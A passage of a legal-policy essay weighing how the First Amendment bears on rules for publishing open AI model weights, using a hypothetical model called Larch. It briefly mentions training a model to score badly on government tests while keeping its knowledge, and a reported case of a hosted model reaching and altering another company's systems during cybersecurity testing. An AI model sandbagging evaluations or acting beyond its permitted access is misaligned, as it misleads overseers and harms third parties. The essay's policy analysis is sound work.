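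Mark and Scher rely on *Holder* because it shows that preventing a future harm can justify restricting speech. They compare dangerous open weights to the training in that case, since both could give violent groups resources they lacked. But the group in *Holder* planned to work directly with organisations it knew were on the government's list. The company that publishes Larch gives it to everyone and has no contact with the few who misuse it. *Holder* also concerned a criminal law, not a licence or an order against publication, so the case does little to weaken the Pentagon Papers standard.

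The law professor David Cole, who argued the case for the losing side, objects that the Court upheld the law without evidence that banning this speech was necessary (Cole, 2013). If he is right, a government defending the ban could hope for similar deference on national security. But it would be unwise to depend on it, because a court could easily limit *Holder* to designated terrorist groups.

If weights are not speech, the ban needs only a rational basis, and judges could use the ordinary rules on injunctions to order the company not to publish. If weights are speech, a ban based on the pathogen test would probably face strict scrutiny, while a similar ban based on hacking ability would be more likely to receive intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*.

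The ban covers models of any size, so it would cover a small model that the licence does not. But it depends on a good test. A developer could train Larch to do badly on the Agency's questions while keeping the knowledge, which is one reason the statute requires measuring an altered copy. Officials would also have to find out about a dangerous release before it happened, and the company would have no duty to tell them.

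The industry letter that Microsoft hosts opposes prohibition, mainly because defenders need capable models. That objection is weaker against a ban on releasing models with one proven biological ability than against a ban on open weights generally, because few hospitals or security teams need a model that is good at growing pathogens.

### Does an injunction help after copies are circulating?

White doubted that an order could do much once other people had the Pentagon Papers. The end of the *Progressive* case supports him. In June 1979 the magazine asked the Wisconsin district court to lift the injunction because two government reports containing the bomb's main ideas, declassified by mistake, had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for years. Warren could not tell whether foreign agents had read them, and he kept the injunction. Articles in a newspaper and a magazine had also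 mentioned some of the ideas, but he thought they were too vague to matter.

That September a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a private citizen, revealing the secret. The government dropped its case the next day. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that the government still considered prosecuting people for the leaks. Morland's article came out in November.

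An order to keep Larch's weights private could stay effective for much longer than the order against the magazine. Morland and Hansen could work out the bomb's secret from public sources, and Hansen's version fitted in a letter. Nobody can work out Larch's weights from hints in a newspaper, so the weights can leak only as a complete file.

However, the damage is greater once the whole file has been released. A country with Morland's article still needed factories and skilled scientists to build a bomb, while someone who downloads Larch needs only a large enough computer to run it.

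Even a very large file can spread before a judge acts. The government got its first temporary order against *The Progressive* one day after it sued, and in a day one person with a gigabit connection could download Kimi K3 six times. Hugging Face could remove the file much sooner if officials asked. It would also have download records, so a judge could find out whether anyone had finished copying the file, which Warren could not. If nobody had, the order would still be worth making.

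Even after many people have Larch, an order could stop the company from publishing an improved version and make the main download sites and American hosts remove the model. That would deter casual users but would not stop a criminal group that already had the file. Judges would have to ask whether such a limited effect was worth the burden on lawful users, especially since the Pentagon Papers justices demanded such a strong justification even for an order that would work.

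### A duty to test and disclose

> Before publishing the weights of a covered model, the developer must test a copy with its safeguards removed and with access to search tools. It must publish the scores and send the full results to the Agency. No official may delay or forbid publication of the weights because of the results.

This rule would require the kind of worst-case testing that OpenAI did for gpt-oss. It is probably not a prior restraint, because no official can stop the release. The company has to spend some weeks testing, but it chooses when to start and can publish the same day it finishes.

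Whether weights are speech matters less to the level of scrutiny here than it does for the other rules, because the company's report is speech either way. In the closest case, xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, AB 2013, the trial judge applied the intermediate test for commercial speech and refused to block the law. The statute above requires only test scores, so it would be easier to defend than the summaries of catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires.

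The rule would restore little coverage directly, since the company could publish Larch the day after reporting that the model gives expert help with pathogens. It would give officials, DNA-synthesis companies and people who protect networks some warning. The same warning would help attackers choose which model to download, which is why the statute sends the full results only to the Agency. A company could weaken the rule by making a poor effort to remove the safeguards, unless the Agency set a minimum level of effort.

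Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that federal testing should include open models. Its example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached and altered another company's systems during cybersecurity testing because an outside firm had set up the test wrongly. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, 1.2, and the article argues that this is no reason to test that version less. The argument is persuasive because Meta could not fix downloaded copies after such an incident.

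Congress could add a 30-day wait between the report and the release. Officials could then warn defenders or ask a judge to enforce the ban. Without the wait, the ban depends on officials hearing about a release in time. But if weights are speech, the government would be delaying every covered release, including harmless ones. A court might compare the wait to Chicago's 28-day permit process, although the city needed that time to plan for events.

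### Liability after harm

> A person who publishes the weights of a covered model without reasonable care is liable for any death, injury or property damage that the release materially helped someone to cause.

This rule does not block any release in advance. If weights are not speech, the rule is close to ordinary negligence law. If they are speech, the First Amendment still limits the rule, because the Supreme Court has held since 1964 that awarding damages can restrict speech as much as a fine does.

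The closest case is *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which the Third Circuit discussed in *Defense Distributed*. Two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to pick wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable. Larch's developer would compare its model to the guide, while the victims would compare it to an aeronautical chart, which the Ninth Circuit described as a tool.

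*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is better for victims. The Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Larch's developer would not concede that, so a court that treated weights as speech might require proof of much more than carelessness.

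Reasonable care would probably include testing an altered copy of the model and considering whether to filter dangerous biology out of the training data. A licence that forbids misuse should be only weak evidence of reasonable care. Özcan and colleagues describe allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

Liability can prevent harm only if the company expects to pay. Suppose someone uses Larch to help cause $50 billion of damage and the company has $4 billion in assets. It can pay for at most 8 percent of the damage, so it has too little reason to be careful. Congress could require insurance, but an insurer would struggle to price a risk with no history. Without logs, victims would also find it hard to prove that the attacker used Larch. A company could avoid most of the risk by releasing the model through a subsidiary with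 no assets, and victims could rarely collect from a laboratory abroad.

Liability would still be useful for harm that is smaller, easier to trace and caused by a company that can pay damages. It also lets developers decide whether to release each model, which matters if regulators are bad at predicting which models are dangerous.

### The rules side by side

| | Licence | Ban above a capability | Test and disclose | Liability |
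|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a prior restraint, if weights are speech? | Yes | The injunction is, the penalty is not | Probably not | No |
| Scrutiny if weights are speech | Strict for biology, perhaps intermediate for hacking, plus the *Freedman* safeguards if content-based | The same for penalties; close to the Pentagon Papers standard for an order in advance | Intermediate, or lighter for plain facts | Unsettled; probably more than carelessness required |
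| Scrutiny if they are not | Rational basis | Rational basis | Still a free-speech question, because the report is speech | Rational basis |
| Closest case | *Bernstein* against it, *Thomas* partly for it | *Corley*, and *Progressive* for an order in advance | The xAI challenge to AB 2013 | *Winter* |
| Coverage recovered | Most, for American developers | Nearly as much, if officials learn of the release in time | Little, mainly warning time | Some, through deterrence |
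| Easiest way round | Train below the threshold, or publish abroad | Publish before officials find out | Test badly | Publish through a company with no assets |

None of the rules could stop a laboratory in China from publishing its weights. The licence and the ban would burden American developers the most and would be the hardest to defend in court if weights are speech.

### The Manhattan Institute's proposal

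Congress could also reward companies for careful releases. The leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed granting the exemption to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

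A rule could offer an exemption to laboratories that agree to have a model evaluated and to publish it if it passes. The free-speech objection to this is weak, because a laboratory that disliked the terms could refuse the exemption and go on as before. The evaluation would come before publication, when it is most useful, and no official would need the power to censor anyone. A rule that also forbade laboratories to publish models that failed would raise some of the same legal questions as a licence.

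The trade would not affect developers that did not want the exemption, including those in China. It would also increase the number of strong models that anyone can download, so it might reduce coverage overall. The Manhattan Institute responds that people are already choosing Chinese models, which accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones. It argues that American replacements would be safer, citing a 2025 government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American models.

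That comparison matters much less for an attacker who fine-tunes the model, so the independent evaluators would have to test altered copies too.

The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would qualify. To qualify, a model has to be good enough to compete with the best Chinese model, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the laboratory's secrets. As Chinese models improve, American models have to become more capable to compete. If the evaluators look only at marginal risk, they may approve increasingly dangerous models every year. If they apply a fixed limit on risk, there may eventually be no model that is both safe enough to publish and good enough for people to choose.
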